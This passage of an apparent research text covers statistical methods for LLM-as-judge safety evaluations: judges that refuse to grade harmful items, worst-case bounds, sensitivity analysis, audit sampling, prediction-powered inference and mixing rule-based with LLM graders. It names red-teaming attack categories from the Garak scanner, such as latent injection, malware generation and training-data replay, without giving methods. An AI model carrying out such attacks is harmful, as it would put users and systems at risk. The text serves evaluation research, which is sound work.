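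### Judges that decline to judge

The clearest way for verdicts to be missing not at random (MNAR) is for the LLM judge to refuse to grade some responses. Harmful material can trigger the judge's safety training or the filters its provider may run.

Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) found such refusals while comparing a small Brazilian Portuguese model with several others in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*. One of their benchmarks, MT-Bench-PT, uses Claude to score responses from 1 to 10. On two of its six safety items, Claude refused to score any model, whatever the response said. Claude's API returns a refusal as a normal reply, not an error, so the software averaged the other four items, and nothing in the report showed that two were missing.

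Menezes and colleagues searched their earlier results and found the same gap in all eight files they had judged on this benchmark. Their reports now show the number of scored items and the number of judge refusals.

Refusals can be far more common. *AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three judges on responses to safe and unsafe prompts in ten African languages and in English translation. The table shows the share of judgments that failed or that the provider blocked.

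| Judge | Safe prompts, English | Safe prompts, African languages | Unsafe prompts, English | Unsafe prompts, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.4% | 10.8% | 62.9% | 70.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 0% | 5.2% | 36.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Azime and colleagues retried each blocked judgment up to three times, so temporary technical faults probably explain little of the blocking. They stopped the Claude run early to save money and used GPT-5.6 Sol for their main evaluation.

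With Gemini as the judge, a keyword fallback would have supplied about 5% of the labels for unsafe English prompts and 36% of those for unsafe African-language prompts. If its refusal phrases were all in English, the fallback would also label most refusals in Hausa or Yoruba as harmful. The African-language harm rate would then be too high because the fallback was used more often and missed more refusals, neither of which reflects how the tested model behaved.

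A judge that rarely refuses isn't necessarily accurate. In *TukaBench*, Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) had three native speakers label responses in each of six African languages. GPT-4.1 agreed with the majority label 80% of the time in Swahili but only 57% in Amharic. When Azime and colleagues checked GPT-5.6 Sol, reviewers accepted at least 87% of its labels in each of three languages. However, the reviewers were asked whether they agreed with the judge's existing label, which probably raised the figure.

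### Did the prompt or the response trigger the refusal?

If the prompt triggers the judge's refusal, as in MT-Bench-PT, no response to that prompt gets a verdict. Models remain comparable on the other prompts because they are all missing the same items. But the harm rate no longer covers the missing prompts, which are probably among the most sensitive. Such gaps are technically MAR, since the prompt is on record. In practice, though, the judge has graded no responses to those prompts, so an analyst has to estimate their harm rate from other prompts and hope that they are similar.

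If a response's content can make the LLM judge decline to grade it, the judge might grade one model's refusal but not another model's harmful instructions for the same request. Such verdicts are missing not at random (MNAR), and a model that complies more often has more missing verdicts.

The *AFRIGUARD* figures don't show whether the prompt or the response caused the judges to decline. The judges rarely declined on safe prompts, but unsafe prompts also tend to produce more harmful responses, so either could be the cause. An evaluator can test this by pairing each affected prompt with a stock refusal and asking the judge to grade the pair. If the judge still declines, the prompt is enough to make it decline. If it grades the stock refusal, something in the original response contributed.

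### Four treatments of a missing verdict

Benchmarks often count a tested model's failure to answer against it. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing questions, scores refusals and unreadable answers as wrong, which also gives every model the same denominator. Even for tested models, a benchmark can also report scores that exclude refusals, as *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) does. Its grader gives −1 to a run without a valid file, and a provider's biological-risk filter blocked 56% of the public tasks for Claude Opus 5.5 and 69% for Claude Fable 5.1.

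A judge's refusal is different because it isn't the tested model's behavior. DataRobot's *safety_refusal*, a test for AI agents, marks a case as inconclusive if a content filter blocks the judge, since a score of 0 would mean the agent had complied with a harmful request. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) records refusals separately from verdicts its software couldn't read. Bin Safi also separates unreadable verdicts from the label "gibberish", which describes the response, not the judge's output.

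Separate records are good practice, but anyone who reports a single harm rate still has to decide how to treat missing verdicts. Consider two cases in which the judge declines to grade 100 of the 1,000 responses in the running example. In the first, it declines because of what the responses say, and leaves 80 of the 200 harmful ones and 20 of the 800 harmless ones ungraded. In the second, it declines because of a few extreme prompts that the tested model nearly always refused, so only 5 of the 100 ungraded responses are harmful. If the judge had graded everything, the harm rate would be 21% in both cases.

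| Treatment of the 100 gaps | Judge reacts to responses | Judge reacts to prompts | Bias relative to the all-LLM rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 15.7% | 22.3% | Too low if the judge would have flagged more of them than of the rest, too high if fewer |
| Count them as harmful | 24.1% | 30.1% | Never too low |
| Count them as safe | 14.1% | 20.1% | Never too high |
| Use the keyword label | 22.5% | 24.4% | Usually too high, but too low if the heuristic misses enough harm |

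Dropping the ungraded responses cuts the harm rate by a quarter in the first case and raises it slightly in the second. The keyword fallback comes closest to the true rate in the first case because most of the ungraded responses are harmful and it catches nearly all of the harmful ones. In the second case, counting the ungraded responses as safe comes closest. The best treatment depends on what triggered the refusals.

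Menezes and colleagues' own results show how a fallback can go wrong for a model that refuses well. On 218 harmful prompts, their keyword rule failed to recognise a refusal in 6 responses, which suggests a harm rate of 2.8%. When they read the six, they found only one real failure, or 0.5%. (They didn't check the responses that the rule had labelled refusals, so the corrected figure carries the verification bias described earlier.)

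### Worst-case bounds

Counting every gap as safe and then every gap as harmful gives the lowest and highest rates that the judge could have produced. The economist Charles Manski made such worst-case bounds the basis of an approach called partial identification, which asks what range of answers the data allow. If f is the coverage and a is the harm rate among the responses that the judge graded, then

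f × a ≤ all-LLM rate ≤ f × a + (1 − f)

Suppose the judge has graded 500 of the 1,000 responses and flagged 105. The overall rate would be 10.5% if it flagged none of the others and 60.5% if it flagged all of them. These bounds hold no matter why the verdicts are missing.

The distance between the bounds always equals the share of missing verdicts, here 50 percentage points. Collecting more responses at the same coverage doesn't reduce that distance. For the unsafe African-language prompts in *AFRIGUARD*, the bounds would be 71 points apart with Claude as the judge, 36 with Gemini and 0.1 with GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a strong reason to choose a judge that rarely declines, provided its verdicts are good enough.

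Bounds would also have prevented the false ranking in the third section, where two identical models had mixed rates of 24% and 42% because of unequal coverage. The bounds are 18.9% to 28.9% for the first model and 6.3% to 76.3% for the second. The second range contains the first, so the verdicts alone don't show which model is more harmful.

The same reasoning applies to scores. On the four safety items that Claude scored in MT-Bench-PT, the final Manacá model averaged 9.00 and a competitor, Tucano2-qwen, averaged 9.75. Each of the two missing items could have received any score from 1 to 10, so the six-item average could be between 6.3 and 9.3 for Manacá and between 6.8 and 9.8 for Tucano2-qwen, and either model could be ahead.

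Worst-case bounds are often too wide to be useful, but an analyst can narrow them by adding assumptions one at a time. In the example with 105 flags, suppose the heuristic labelled 255 of the 500 ungraded responses harmful.

| Assumption about the 500 ungraded responses | All-LLM rate |
|---|---|
| None | 10.5% to 60.5% |
| The judge would flag at most 10% of those that the heuristic labelled not harmful | 10.5% to 38.5% |
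| In addition, it would flag 20% to 60% of those that the heuristic labelled harmful | 15.6% to 28.3% |
| It would flag them at the same rate as the graded ones | 21% |

We can partly check the assumptions against the graded half, where the judge flagged about 7% of the responses that the heuristic had labelled not harmful and 35% of those it had labelled harmful. The second and third rows leave some margin on either side of these rates, but they could still be wrong if the ungraded half is very different. The last row gives a single number only because it assumes that whether a verdict is missing doesn't depend on what the response says.

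The way the team chose responses for the judge can justify another kind of assumption. If it sent the most suspicious-looking ones, the ungraded responses are probably no more harmful than the graded ones. In that version of the example, the judge flags 153 of its 500 responses, so the worst-case bounds are 15.3% and 65.3%. The assumption lowers the upper bound to 30.6%, and the narrower range still contains the correct 21%.

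Recording the reason for each gap can help even more. Jiang and Ding (2018), in *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification*, use different types of missing data to narrow worst-case bounds on HIV prevalence in Malawi. Suppose a team sent only a random 550 of the 1,000 responses to the judge, which graded 500, flagged 105 of those and declined the other 50. The 450 responses that the team never sent are missing completely at random, so they should resemble the 550. Apart from sampling error, the only uncertainty is about the roughly 9% of responses that the judge declined or would decline, so the all-LLM rate is between 19.1% and 28.2%. If the log had recorded only "no verdict" for every gap, the range would be 10.5% to 60.5%.

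### Sensitivity analysis

A sensitivity analysis shows how the result changes as an untestable assumption changes. A common method adds a shift parameter, δ, to the prediction made under MAR:

flag rate among ungraded responses = rate predicted under MAR + δ

If δ is zero, the verdicts are effectively missing at random. If δ is positive, the judge would find more harm in the ungraded responses than the recorded data suggest. The overall rate changes by (1 − f) × δ.

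In the example with suspicious-looking responses, the MAR estimate was 28.0% overall and 25.4% for the ungraded half. With half the verdicts missing, the overall rate is 28.0 + 0.5 × δ:

| δ, in percentage points | Ungraded half | All 1,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| +10 | 35.4% | 33.0% |
| 0 | 25.4% | 28.0% |
| −6 | 19.4% | 25.0% |
| −14 (the correct value) | 11.4% | 21.0% |

Suppose a second model has complete LLM grading and a harm rate of 25%. The first model looks more harmful at δ = 0, but the order reverses if δ is below −6. An analyst can't calculate δ from the data, but can judge whether −6 is plausible. That value is clearly plausible here because someone deliberately sent only the suspicious-looking responses to the judge, so the analyst shouldn't claim that the first model is more harmful.

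Tomova and colleagues, writing about survey modes, describe a result as reassuring when only an implausibly large effect would change the conclusion. A single δ can still hide differences between groups. If most of the responses the judge declines to grade come from one model, that model needs its own range of δ values. The analyst should also choose the range before seeing which values preserve the preferred conclusion.

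### Selection models

Selection models try to estimate the relationship between missingness and harm that a sensitivity analysis only varies. The best-known version comes from the economist James Heckman, who developed it in the 1970s to study wages, which researchers can observe only for people with jobs. For graders, a model of this kind has two equations:

verdict recorded if: effects of recorded variables + e₁ > 0

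response flagged if: effects of recorded variables + e₂ > 0

The terms e₁ and e₂ stand for everything that isn't recorded. The model usually assumes that both follow a bell curve and have correlation ρ. If ρ is zero, the verdicts are MAR. If ρ is negative, whatever makes a response more likely to get a flag also makes it less likely to get a verdict, as when a judge declines to grade harmful text.

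Software can estimate ρ and produce a corrected harm rate even though observed data can't distinguish MAR from MNAR, because the extra information comes from the model's assumptions. If the same variables appear in both equations, the estimate of ρ depends on the exact shape of the assumed curves. Nobody can check that shape for the missing verdicts, and another analyst could choose a different one, fit the data equally well and get a different harm rate.

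The estimate is more credible with an instrument, a variable that affects whether a verdict exists but is otherwise unrelated to whether the judge would flag the response. The number of attempts allowed can serve as an instrument if the team sets it at random. For example, if the judge sometimes declines to grade a response but grades it on a second or third try, the team could split 1,000 responses into random halves and allow one attempt in the first half and up to four in the second.

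| | One attempt | Up to four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 500 | 500 |
| Verdicts | 400 | 450 |
| Flags | 60 | 80 |
| Flags as a share of verdicts | 15.0% | 17.8% |

Because the halves are alike on average, the extra attempts account for the roughly 50 additional verdicts and 20 additional flags. The judge flagged about 40% of the responses that were harder to grade, compared with 15% of the others. This is evidence that the verdicts are missing not at random (MNAR), which the first half alone could not have provided.

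The second half still has 50 responses without a verdict. If the judge would flag none of them, the harm rate is 16%, and if it would flag all of them, it is 26%. A selection model would produce a figure in that range by extending its assumed curve to the responses that the judge never graded. It would be better to have a person read them, since there are so few and their text is on file.

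## How can re-grading a random sample correct the harm rate?

A team can correct a harm rate by estimating how often the grader errs and adjusting the reported rate with a formula, or by re-grading a random sample of responses and scaling up the result. The formula works only if the estimated error rates hold for the responses being graded. Re-grading a random sample requires far weaker assumptions, because the team decides how to draw the sample.

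### Adjusting for known error rates

In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for screening tests that make mistakes. It solves the earlier equation for a grader's reported rate to find the true one:

true rate = (reported rate − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

In the running example of 1,000 responses, the keyword heuristic marks 51% as harmful. Its sensitivity is 0.95 and its false positive rate is 0.40, so the formula gives (0.51 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40) = 0.11 / 0.55, or 20%, which is the true harm rate.

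Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply this correction to LLM judges. They estimate the judge's error rates from a calibration set, in which every response has both a human label and a judge's label, and they add a confidence interval. Apart from small-sample adjustments, the interval uses this standard error:

√[ r(1 − r)/n + (1 − p)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + p² × s(1 − s)/m₁ ] / (s − f)

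Here r is the reported rate on n responses, p the corrected rate, s the sensitivity and f the false positive rate. The calibration set contains m₁ truly harmful responses and m₀ harmless ones. In simulations, these 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, while intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never did. However, the corrected intervals are wider. On data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers, the corrected intervals for six models' win rates were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

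Lee and colleagues also argue that the correction stays valid when the true rate in the test differs from the rate in the calibration set. In the running example, if only 5% of responses were harmful and the heuristic's error rates stayed the same, the heuristic would label 42.75% harmful, and the formula would return exactly 5%. Subtracting the 31-point excess measured at the old harm rate would instead give about 12%.

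The correction requires the grader's sensitivity and false positive rate to be the same in both sets. Lee and colleagues justify this assumption by noting that evaluators usually keep the same judge and prompt. But keeping them the same isn't enough if the grader makes more errors on some kinds of response than on others.

### When error rates differ between groups

The heuristic's false positive rate is 0.70 on verbose refusals and 0.10 on terse ones, which averages to 0.40 overall. The table applies the formula to two possible sets of 500 responses labeled by the heuristic, one where the refusals are verbose and one where they are terse. In both sets, 20% of the responses are truly harmful.

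| Heuristic's group | Flagged | Corrected with 0.40 | Corrected with the group's own rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful, 400 verbose refusals | 75% | 63.6% | 20% |
| 100 harmful, 400 terse refusals | 27% | −23.6% | 20% |

If the two groups came from two equally harmful models, the correction would make the comparison worse by widening the gap between their keyword harm rates from 48 points to 87. The formula divides every difference by 0.55, including differences that come only from the grader.

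Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this effect in real data. Two LLM judges graded exam answers from two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In biology, Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. One judge's raw labels put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened the gap to 33 points (95% interval: 19 to 49). The judge was much better at grading Qwen's answers than Gemma's.

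In mathematics, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the judges' measured error rates did not clearly differ between them. Correcting both models with the same error rates still put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind, with intervals that excluded zero. So sharing error rates between models can be unsafe even when a test finds no significant difference in those rates.

The obvious remedy is to estimate error rates separately for each kind of response. Lee and colleagues mention this as an extension, for example with separate rates for short and long responses, and their conference poster gives a formula that corrects each group separately and then averages the results. This works if the analyst knows which groups matter. The refusal style in the example is easy to identify, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judge accuracy depended on the combination of attack, model and category.

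Even with the right groups, the formula can be very imprecise. For verbose refusals, the denominator is only 0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25. Estimating the false positive rate at 0.65 would give a corrected harm rate of 33%, while estimating it at 0.75 would give zero. With 100 harmful and 100 harmless calibration responses, the corrected rate for this group would have a standard error of about 17 points. If people instead labelled a random 200 of the group's responses and the analyst used the share labelled harmful as the estimate, the standard error would be under 3 points.

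The false positive rate is especially important when harm is rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates what share of views go to posts that break its rules. If the true share is 0.1%, an LLM labeller with a false positive rate of 0.1% nearly doubles the estimate. Pinterest estimates the labeller's error rates on posts drawn with the same random sampling scheme as the main estimate, because a test set chosen for convenience could give the wrong rates.

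*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses the simpler correction that Gao recommends, which multiplies the judge's harm rate by its precision. This removes false alarms but doesn't add back the harmful responses the judge missed. In the running example, the judge flags 210 responses, of which 170 are harmful, so the corrected rate would be 17% instead of the true 20%. The study couldn't count the misses because people labelled only responses that its filtering judge had flagged. Labelling all the others would have cost too much, but labelling a random sample of them would have allowed an estimate.

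### Re-grading with known probabilities

Suppose the keyword heuristic graded the verbose refusals, so the mixed harm rate is 48%. The team draws 100 of the 500 keyword-graded responses at random and runs the original LLM judge on them. On average, the judge flags 21 as harmful. Each sampled response represents five in the group, so the estimate for the group is 105. The judge had already flagged 105 of its own 500, which brings the total to 210 out of 1,000, or 21%, the same rate as if the LLM had graded every response. The standard error of this estimate is about 1.8 percentage points.

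The team doesn't need to know how responses were originally assigned to graders, because every response in one group already has an LLM verdict and the team picks at random which responses in the other group get one. If someone had sent the judge 160 of the 200 harmful responses because they looked suspicious, the same audit would still give 21% on average, with a standard error of 1.4 points. Regression failed in this case because no one had recorded the reason for the assignment.

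Nor does the audit need any assumption about error rates. It measures the judge's verdicts directly and doesn't infer them from keyword labels. (If the judge declines to grade part of the sample, the worst-case bounds of the previous section still apply to that part.)

Precision depends mainly on the size of the audit. Re-grading 250 of the 500 responses instead of 100 would halve the standard error from 1.8 to 0.9 points, and re-grading all 500 would reduce it to zero. These figures describe only the 1,000 responses in the dataset. If the team treats those responses as a sample of what the model would do on similar prompts, the standard error with 100 re-graded responses rises to 2.2 points.

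An audit can also correct the false ranking from the third section, where the judge had graded 90% of one model's responses and 30% of an identical model's. If the judge re-grades 100 keyword-labelled responses from each model, it will have graded all of the first model's responses, and the second model's harm rate can be estimated with a standard error of 2.6 points. Both rates then centre on 21%. This takes 200 calls to the judge.

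The sampling probabilities don't have to be equal. Let πᵢ be the probability that response i gets an LLM verdict, and let Aᵢ be 1 if it has one and 0 if not. The all-LLM rate among n responses is then

(1/n) × Σ Aᵢ × Lᵢ / πᵢ

where Lᵢ is the LLM label. This is inverse-probability weighting. In the audit above, π is 1 for the responses that the judge had already graded and 0.2 for the rest, so each flag in the audit counts as five. If the team re-graded half of the jailbreak responses and a tenth of the plain ones, flags would count as two and ten.

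The method in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) has a central assumption that the researcher knows each response's probability of being selected for re-grading and that every probability is above zero. A strict cascade violates the second condition unless a random share of the keyword refusals also goes to the judge. Picking responses by eye violates the first because nobody knows what chance each response had of being selected.

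Dobi and colleagues report that Pinterest has run unequal sampling daily for over a year. Its system draws posts with a probability that rises with their number of views and with a risk score from its safety models, and an LLM labels them. The estimate divides each label by the post's sampling probability, so a poor risk score makes it less precise but doesn't bias it. Pinterest adds a small constant to the score so that low-risk posts can still be drawn. It keeps the actual rates confidential, so outsiders can't check them. A safety team could find rare harmful responses in the same way, using scores from a classifier that takes little compute to run.

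Very unequal selection probabilities make the estimate sensitive to individual judging errors. A flagged response with a 1% chance of selection counts as 100 responses, so a single judging error on it would move the rate in the running example by ten points. Dobi and colleagues therefore send the most influential positives to human experts when the estimate jumps.

### Using the keyword labels too

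The audit above ignores the keyword labels of the 400 responses it didn't re-grade, though those labels may still carry information. In 1970, the statistician Aaron Tenenbein analysed a design called double sampling, in which a cheap, fallible method classifies everything and an accurate one classifies a random subsample. For graders, the estimate is the Begg and Greenes correction from the section on cascades, applied to a random sample.

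In the verbose group, the judge would flag about 25.3% of the responses that the heuristic labelled harmful and 8.2% of the others. Weighting these rates by each label's share of the group gives an estimated harm rate of 0.75 × 25.3% + 0.25 × 8.2% = 21%. Drawing the sample at random guarantees that the assumption that was doubtful in medicine holds here.

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, is a more recent method for the same problem. Written for the keyword-graded group, its tuned version is

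LLM rate = (average L in the sample) + λ × (average H in the whole group − average H in the sample)

The second term corrects for a chance difference between the sample's keyword-flag rate and the whole group's. Suppose the heuristic had flagged 80 of the 100 sampled responses but only 75% of the whole group. The formula would then lower the estimate by 5 × λ percentage points. The original form of PPI sets λ to 1, so it subtracts five points, which is too much if keyword flags are a weak predictor of the judge's verdict.

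The next table gives the standard error, in percentage points, of the overall rate after an audit of 100 responses. It assumes that the two graders err independently within each kind of response.

| Method | Heuristic got the verbose refusals | Heuristic got the terse refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Re-graded responses alone | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Keyword labels with full weight (λ = 1) | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Keyword labels with the best weight | 1.8 (λ = 0.17) | 1.5 (λ = 0.55) |

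In the verbose group, giving the keyword labels full weight makes the estimate worse than leaving them out, because it adds the heuristic's noise. The best weight for them there is close to zero. In the terse group, the heuristic rarely mislabels a refusal, so the keyword labels improve the estimate.

The best λ is roughly the covariance of H and L divided by the variance of H. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, for yes-or-no labels, PPI with this weight is as precise in large samples as maximum likelihood, and that no other method in a broad class does better with the same information. Ordinary PPI is less precise, and the Rogan–Gladen formula is less precise still. One reason is that Rogan–Gladen uses the audited responses only to estimate the grader's error rates, although those responses are also a random sample that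 can be used to estimate the harm rate directly.

Chen and colleagues tested the methods on human votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, with human labels on a random tenth of each set. Tuned PPI gave intervals 27 to 30 points wide, compared with 76 to 96 for Rogan–Gladen. Most of that advantage came from the human labels. The two LLM judges were so weak that, by the formula, discarding their votes would have widened the tuned intervals by at most about a tenth.

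An analyst has to estimate λ from the audit, which is risky when the audit is tiny. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) therefore presents software that moderates the estimated weight and does not report any statistics with fewer than 15 human labels. Based on simulations, Arawjo suggests that approximate labels are worth using when their squared correlation with the accurate labels is at least 0.4, and are too poor to use when it is below 0.2. When keyword labels stand in for the judge's, the squared correlation between the two is 0.03 in the verbose group and 0.36 in the terse one.

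Egami and colleagues' method, design-based supervised learning, can use more than the keyword label. A statistical model first predicts the accurate label of every response from whatever is on record, such as the prompt type, the tested model and the length of the response. Each response then gets a corrected label:

corrected label = g + (A / π) × (L − g)

where g is the prediction. A response outside the audit keeps its prediction, say 0.25. With a sampling probability of 0.2, a re-graded response gets 4 if the judge flags it and −1 if not. Such numbers mean nothing for a single response, but their average is right even if the prediction model is bad. To prevent the model from fitting its own training data too closely, the method splits the data and predicts each part from the others.

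The analyst can also use these corrected labels in a regression. In the section on surveys, controlling for the grader created a false difference between two identical models. If the analyst instead regresses the corrected labels on the model and leaves the grader out, the expected difference is zero.

Egami and colleagues tested the method on 17 existing sets of texts with known labels, combining an LLM's labels with 100 accurate ones per set. On a set about toxic language, estimates from the LLM's labels alone were off by 35 points, and their 95% intervals never contained the true value. The corrected estimate had almost no bias, and its intervals contained the true value 94.8% of the time. But its typical error was 4.9 points, barely below the 5.0 from the 100 accurate labels alone. On a set about misinformation, where the LLM was right 78% of the time, adding its labels reduced the typical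 error from 5.0 to 4.3 points. The correction prevented bad LLM labels from biasing the estimate, but LLM labels had to be reasonably good to reduce the number of accurate labels needed.

### The judge's rate or the true rate?

An audit with the LLM judge estimates the harm rate the judge would produce if it graded every response. Even re-grading all 1,000 responses in the running example would not remove the judge's one-point bias. To estimate the true rate, people have to label the random sample.

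Even when a judge agrees closely with people, re-grading a random sample is still necessary. Arawjo finds that, for many numerical measures of agreement, testing raw judge scores is most likely to produce a false positive when agreement is "almost perfect". Egami and colleagues simulated a regression with labels that were 90% accurate, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time.

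A human audit can correct a mixed rate without any more LLM verdicts. Suppose people label a random sample of 100 from all 1,000 responses in the verbose version of the example, where the mixed rate is 48%. An analyst can combine those labels with different records to estimate the true rate. The table gives the standard error of each estimate under the best possible weighting.

| Combined with the 100 human labels | Standard error in points |
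|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.8 |
| The mixed labels | 3.4 |
| The mixed labels and which grader produced each | 3.1 |
| LLM verdicts on all 1,000 responses | 2.3 |

All four estimates centre on 20%. Recording which grader produced each label helps because a "harmful" label from the LLM judge is right 81% of the time here, while one from the keyword heuristic is right only 25% of the time. Getting an LLM verdict for every item helps more, and makes the 100 human labels as informative as about 260 would be on their own.

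Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if a judge is no more accurate than the model under evaluation, no unbiased method can save more than half of the human labels, however many responses the judge grades. For yes-or-no labels, adding the judge's grades makes each human label worth at most 1 / (1 − ρ²) human labels used alone, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's label and the true one. When the judge is no more accurate than the model, ρ² is at most one half, so each human label is worth at most two.

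In a safety test, the model's "accuracy" is the share of its responses that are safe, so the limit applies when the judge agrees with people no more often than the model responds safely. In the running example, the judge is right on 93% of responses and 80% are safe, so the limit doesn't apply and the saving can exceed one half. With the same judge, the limit does apply to a model that responds safely at least 93% of the time. 100 human labels are then worth about 160 if 5% of responses are harmful, but only about 113 if 1% are, so the judge helps least with the safest models, which are the ones evaluators would most like to tell apart.

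Dorner and colleagues found similarly modest savings in practice. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, the factor stayed below two except when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. They also prove that high agreement does not guarantee any saving. A judge can agree with people on almost every response and have no overall bias, yet its labels can be uncorrelated with theirs. This can happen when harm is rare and the judge flags the right number of responses but the wrong ones.

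The proof assumes that every response is equally likely to get a human label, so it does not apply to unequal sampling, which can be more precise. Suppose 5% of 1,000 responses are harmful. The judge would flag 90 responses, including about 42 of the 50 harmful ones. Human labels on 100 responses drawn uniformly at random would give the estimated harm rate a standard error of 2.1 percentage points, or 1.6 if the estimate also uses the judge's labels at their best weight. Labelling a random 35 of the 90 flagged responses and 65 of the other 910 would reduce it to about 1.1. But more than half of such samples would include none of the harmful responses that the judge missed, and the usual formula would then estimate the uncertainty about those misses as zero. The analyst would need an interval designed for small counts, or more human labels on the responses that the judge did not flag.

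## When is it right to use several graders, and what should be reported?

For some prompts, a rule can grade responses more reliably than a language model can, and it nearly always costs less. Using one LLM judge for every prompt is therefore not always the best choice, even for a team that can afford it. A comparison between models can still be fair with several graders if the team assigns graders to prompts before it has any responses and uses the same assignment for every model.

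### Rules and judges in the Garak scanner

Garak, a widely used open-source scanner, sends a model many kinds of attack, each with a default grader, and reports a success rate for each kind. Of its built-in graders, 82% are rules such as string matchers, and the rest are models. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) ran 25 attack categories against GPT-5-mini, Command A and Mistral Small, and collected about 23,000 prompt-response pairs. Garak's default grader and an LLM judge, Grok-4.1, each labeled every pair.

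The two labels differed on more than 5% of pairs in 22 of the 25 categories, and in six of those they differed on more than half. To estimate which grader was right, Erez and colleagues had another LLM, GPT-5.2, label the pairs in those 22 categories, and counted a grader's label as accurate if it matched GPT-5.2's. They also tried GPT-4o and Phi-4 as judges. The table gives the accuracy for eight categories and the average over all 22.

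| Attack category | Default grader | Grok-4.1 | GPT-4o | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 2.0% | 93.7% | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| MalwareGen | 20.7% | 95.3% | 96.0% | 86.3% |
| Divergence | 37.0% | 100% | 98.1% | 75.9% |
| Latent Injection | 89.3% | 91.3% | 91.7% | 74.7% |
| ANSI Escape | 89.3% | 89.0% | 64.3% | 75.3% |
| AV Spam Scanning | 100% | 97.8% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Leak Replay | 88.0% | 79.0% | 60.7% | 57.0% |
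| TAP | 82.1% | 74.6% | 85.1% | 94.0% |
| Average of all 22 | 72.4% | 89.3% | 85.3% | 82.0% |

The default graders beat Grok-4.1 in four categories: ANSI Escape, AV Spam Scanning, Leak Replay and TAP. In the first three, they also beat GPT-4o and Phi-4. Those three attacks try to make a model output, respectively, control codes for text terminals, test signatures that antivirus and spam filters recognise, and passages from the training data. A program can search for exact strings like these without understanding the response. TAP, in which one LLM keeps rewriting the attack on another, is weaker evidence for rule-based grading because GPT-4o and Phi-4 both beat the default grader there.

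The default grader for Misleading was right 2% of the time. Reversing its labels would have made it right 98% of the time, so it was presumably checking for something other than the attack's goal. Misleading, MalwareGen and Divergence account for about three fifths of the accuracy gap between the default graders and Grok-4.1.

Erez and colleagues then replaced the default graders with Grok-4.1 one category at a time, starting with the largest gains. The first few replacements raised accuracy from 72% to 81.9% and added $0.15 to the roughly $15 cost of a scan. Further replacements brought accuracy to 88.6% for $1.66. Accuracy peaked at 89.9% with 17 graders replaced, then fell to 89.3% with all replaced, at an extra cost of $5.25. Latent Injection alone used almost half of the judge's input tokens, and accuracy in that category rose by two points.

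The best mixture's 0.6-point advantage over Grok-4.1 alone is too small to rely on. The researchers used the same labels to choose which graders to replace and to measure accuracy, so the advantage would probably shrink on new responses. The labels also came from an LLM, GPT-5.2, which may share some mistakes with an LLM judge. GPT-5.2 agreed with one human annotator, the paper's first author, on 93% of 200 items, an average of only eight per category. In 10 of the 14 disagreements, GPT-5.2 labeled the attack successful and the annotator did not. Three of those 10 were in ANSI Escape, where the default grader led Grok-4.1 by only 0.3 points.

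The evidence that mixing graders saves money is more convincing. A mixture of rules and Grok-4.1 came within a point of the accuracy of Grok-4.1 alone, for about a third of the extra cost.

### Choosing a grader for each task

In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) chose graders by task from the start. Of the benchmark's 400 text requests, 100 ask for copyrighted material. For these, a program compares hashes, short fingerprints computed from text, to check whether the response contains the protected passage. A version of Llama 2 trained as a grader handles the other 300. The hash check has no prompt to reword, which is a clear advantage because Zhang found that rewording an LLM judge's prompt could move the copyright rate by 39.6 points. Hashes also let the developers publish the check without publishing the copyrighted text.

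However, the two graders have different standards. On the other 300 requests, a clear attempt counts as a success, even if it produces a keylogger script that doesn't work. On copyright requests, the model has to produce the actual text. Mazeika and colleagues attribute the relatively low success rates on copyright to this requirement. Those rates also rose in the largest models, probably because small models can't reproduce the passages. On the other requests, robustness was unrelated to size within a model family.

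An overall rate across both kinds of request therefore partly measures memory. Suppose two models each comply with 40% of the other 300 requests, and both try to answer 20 of the copyright requests, but only the larger model can recall the text. The smaller model's overall rate is 30% and the larger model's is 35%, although they are equally willing to comply. Publishing the copyright rate separately would make the cause obvious.

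Rules also suit tests of AI agents, where a program can often check what happened instead of interpreting what the agent wrote. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes such checks of the environment's final state as reliable but hard to extend to new kinds of risk.

It also makes sense to use several graders when some questions have a fixed format. *MoveBench* (2026), a benchmark for sports and health coaching, grades multiple-choice answers by exact match and open answers with three LLM judges. Its overall score weights each format by the number of items successfully scored for that model. If the judges fail to score some of one model's open answers, multiple-choice items make up more of that model's score, and the mix of graders differs between models. Using the same format weights for every model would prevent this.

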